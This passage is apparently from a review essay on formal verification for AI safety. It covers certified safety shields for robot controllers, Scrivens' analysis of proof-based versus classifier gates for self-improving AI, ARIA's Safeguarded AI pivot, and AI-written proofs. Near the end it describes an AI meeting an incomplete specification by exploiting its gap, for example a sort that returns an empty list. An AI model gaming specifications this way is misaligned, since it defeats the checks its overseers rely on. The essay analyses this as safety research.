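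The safety module has only two layers of 32 neurons. For the indoor robot, its input is 11 laser distance measurements, and its possible actions are to turn left, turn right or drive forward. One version of the controller uses SmolVLA, an existing robot model with about 450 million parameters, while the accompanying safety module has roughly 2,000 weights.

A typical property forbids an action when an obstacle is too close in some direction. If the property holds for every list of numbers the controller could send, the robot avoids the forbidden action even when the large model misreads the scene or the instruction.

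The verifier divides the module's inputs into a region where the properties hold and a region where they are not guaranteed to hold. In the second region, a run-time "shield" checks each action and replaces unsafe ones. The table shows the results in simulation.

| Task | Inputs certified | Minutes to verify | Violations without shield | Success without shield | Success with shield |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
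| Simple 2D arena | 99.4% | 0.4 | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Indoor robot, custom controller | 78.9% | 25 | 1.3% | 73.1% | 71.3% |
| Indoor robot, SmolVLA | 91.2% | 45 | 2.7% | 80.1% | 68.2% |
| Outdoor four-legged robot | 82.7% | 55 | 1.6% | 89.6% | 87.2% |

With the shield, no task had any violations, but the effect on success rates varied. With SmolVLA, the success rate fell by 12 percentage points even though the shield replaced only 1.13% of actions.

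Corsi and colleagues also tested the shield on a real indoor robot. In 18 runs with the shield on, the robot reached its goal 61.1% of the time and never collided. With the shield off, it reached its goal equally often but collided in 27.8% of runs. This is encouraging, but 18 runs without a collision show only, with 95% confidence, that the collision rate with the shield on is below about 15%.

The certificate is a statistical guarantee that allows some of the certified region to be unsafe. The verifier works partly by sampling, and its settings aim for 99.99% confidence that at most 0.5% of the region's volume is unsafe. But a robot doesn't visit all inputs equally often. Suppose it encounters some narrow situation, such as squeezing through doorways, 20 times as often as even coverage would imply. For the indoor robot with the custom controller, the paper's bound on the violation rate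 is then 0.5% × 20 × 78.9%, or about 8% of steps. A complete verifier might remove the problem for a network this small.

The properties also concern single decisions and depend on what the sensors can detect. Corsi and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't express a rule such as "don't put a glass near the edge of the table", because the laser can't recognize a glass. Avoiding every danger of that kind is left to the large model, which no proof covers.

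### Do self-improving systems need proofs?

Scrivens (2026), in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Safety Verification for Self-Improving Systems*, makes a much broader claim, that AI systems which modify themselves can't stay both safe and useful unless proofs control the process. In the paper's setting, a system repeatedly proposes changes to its own weights, and a gate accepts or rejects each one. At step n, the gate accepts an unsafe change with probability δₙ and a safe change with probability TPRₙ (for "true positive rate"). Scrivens wants two things at once:

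- The sum of all δₙ is finite, so the system has a positive chance of never accepting an unsafe change.
- The sum of all TPRₙ is infinite, so the system never stops accepting safe ones.

The main theorem concerns gates that classify each change from a few measured features. It assumes that safe and unsafe changes overlap, in the sense that unsafe changes sometimes produce any set of feature values that safe changes do. A standard inequality then gives

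TPRₙ ≤ C × δₙ^β,

where C is a constant and β is less than 1. If the features of safe and unsafe changes follow bell curves one standard deviation apart, β is 2/3. Suppose the gate becomes stricter over time, with δₙ = 1/n². Then TPRₙ is at most C/n^(4/3), and these terms have a finite sum. The gate would eventually reject almost everything.

The theorem doesn't cover every way of tightening the gate. Scrivens notes that a classifier could in principle meet both conditions if δₙ fell more slowly, for example as 1/(n ln² n), so a second theorem covers a fixed number of steps. With the same bell curves and a total risk budget of 1, the best possible classifier accepts about 9 of 100 safe changes, but only about 87 of a million.

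For comparison, Scrivens describes a gate based on proof. It starts with weights θ₀ already proved safe with a margin m. If the relevant behavior changes by at most L for each unit of change in the weights, then all weights within a distance r = m/L of θ₀ are also safe. The gate accepts changes that keep the weights inside this ball and rejects the rest, so it never accepts an unsafe change. Scrivens estimates that it would accept about 500,000 changes in a million steps, assuming that half of the safe changes fall inside the ball.

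The mathematics of the inequality is standard, but the comparison is less fair than it looks because the classifier uses only a few features. The ball is also a yes-or-no rule, and it contains safe changes but no unsafe ones. The assumption that safe and unsafe changes overlap is therefore false for any gate with access to all the weights. If one of the classifier's features were the distance from θ₀, it could apply the same rule as the ball. Knowing the ball's size would still require a proof, but the theorem is about gates that lack information and doesn't establish a general difference between proof and classification.

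The accepted changes also provide little evidence about improvement. However many the system accepts, they all lie within a ball of radius r around the original weights. Before the system can go farther, someone must prove a new center safe, and Scrivens assumes that this full check requires a lot of resources. With L calculated by formula, the ball has room for about 3.5 training steps for a network like GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, and 2.3 for a model with the dimensions of the 7-billion-parameter Qwen-7B.

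An experiment on GPT-2 used a narrow definition of "safe". Only 147,456 of the model's 124 million parameters could change, and Scrivens counted the model as safe if its perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text, stayed below twice its value after a short round of training. A model can predict text very well and still give instructions for making a weapon, so a guarantee about perplexity doesn't rule out most of the harms people worry about.

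In this experiment, Scrivens estimated L from 100 random directions and multiplied the estimate by five for safety. With m = 16.31 and L = 0.168, the formula gives a radius of about 97, but Scrivens capped it at 2.53. All 50 changes tested within that radius were safe, while 8 of 100 tested outside it were unsafe. Unless all eight were at least 97 units from the center, the estimate of L was too low, and without the cap the formula would have certified unsafe weights. Scrivens does call the result conditional on the estimate.

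The paper concludes that safety gates for self-improving AI should use verification instead of classification. This is reasonable advice where safety has an exact definition, as it does for a controller that must avoid obstacles in a fixed list of scenarios. The results don't support the same advice for general-purpose AI, because the proof-based gate needs a starting model already proved safe, and nobody has defined what it would mean to prove a general-purpose model safe.

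### What happened to Safeguarded AI

Safeguarded AI started in 2024, with £59 million from ARIA, as an attempt to put the guaranteed-safety proposal into practice. The original plan was to show that frontier AI could do valuable work under mathematical guarantees in areas such as energy, and so build agreement that powerful AI should act only through gatekeepers.

By late 2026, the programme was still running, but with a different goal. In November 2025, Dalrymple cancelled the selection of a team to develop specialized machine learning for the gatekeeper approach. In ARIA's interview *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explained that frontier models had advanced faster than expected and would probably soon have the necessary abilities anyway. The £18 million set aside for this work went to tools for writing and checking proofs.

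ARIA also dropped a planned second round of funding for physical applications and turned to cybersecurity. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page, rapid progress had disproved the hypothesis that developers might not make high-risk AI openly available. In May 2026, Ammann added that timely international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely. As of September 2026, some of the theory projects had closed, others continued, and teams could still apply for cybersecurity funding, according to ARIA's *Funded projects* page. The programme is due to end in late 2027.

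The new plan mostly concerns software that AI systems write. One early idea was a firewall, proved correct, to protect the internet connections of power grids and water systems. Focusing on software avoids much of Dickson's second objection, because a programming language, unlike a city or a cell, has an exact definition. A verified firewall would make an AI-assisted cyberattack harder, but it would not limit what the attacking AI tries to do.

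### What AI-written proofs make easier

By late 2026, AI systems had proved major open problems in mathematics, with proofs that a computer can check. Engineers have begun to use similar systems on ordinary software and hardware. Fonseca's *Full-stack verification is the new trend* describes how Aristotle, an AI agent from Harmonic, fixed bugs in a C library for arithmetic with large numbers and proved that a faster version gives the same results as the original. Another company, SF-Tensor, is formalizing the instruction language of NVIDIA's graphics processors to prove that programs for them are correct. Such work could narrow the gap between a network as verified and the same network running on actual software and hardware.

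A small checker can confirm what the AI found, just as it can check a verifier's proofs, so AI can take over much of the expert labor that has made formal verification expensive. Ammann expects the same division of labor for neural certificates, such as learned Lyapunov functions.

But better search can't find a short proof where none exists, and the hardness results for ReLU networks suggest that some true properties have no short proof. The patternless errors that Gross and colleagues found in their small transformers hint at a similar problem in ordinary trained networks. An AI may do better by designing a different network, or a conventional program, that comes with a short proof.

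Dickson doubted in 2024 that advances in AI would transform formal verification before it was too late. That now looks too pessimistic about finding proofs. However, much of the doubt concerned models of the physical world, and AI's success in mathematics is weak evidence about those, because a mathematical problem is already stated exactly.

Someone still has to choose the specification, and it can be incomplete. Suppose someone asks an AI for a sorting program and a proof that its output is always in order. A program that always returns an empty list meets this specification, because an empty list is never out of order. The specification should also have required the output to contain the same items as the input. Dalrymple says in ARIA's interview that a proof checker is much harder for an AI to cheat than a set of tests, because a proof has to cover every case. That is true of the stated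 property, but a system that searches hard for any program that passes is also more likely to find one that exploits a gap in the specification.

Ammann argues that as proof search scales up, trust depends increasingly on the specifications and the assumptions around them, so people must examine these with particular care. The programme is funding tools to help reviewers do this, for instance by showing them edge cases and hidden assumptions. AI could also draft the specification, but someone would still have to judge whether the draft matches what people want, and a long formal document may be as hard to review as the program it describes.

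The world model has to be checked against the world, which takes measurements as well as reasoning. An AI can suggest experiments and spot inconsistencies, but a proof checker only confirms that conclusions follow from the equations. Even if an AI had written a flawless proof about the inaccurate model of the impact wrench, only a test on the real tool would have revealed the error.
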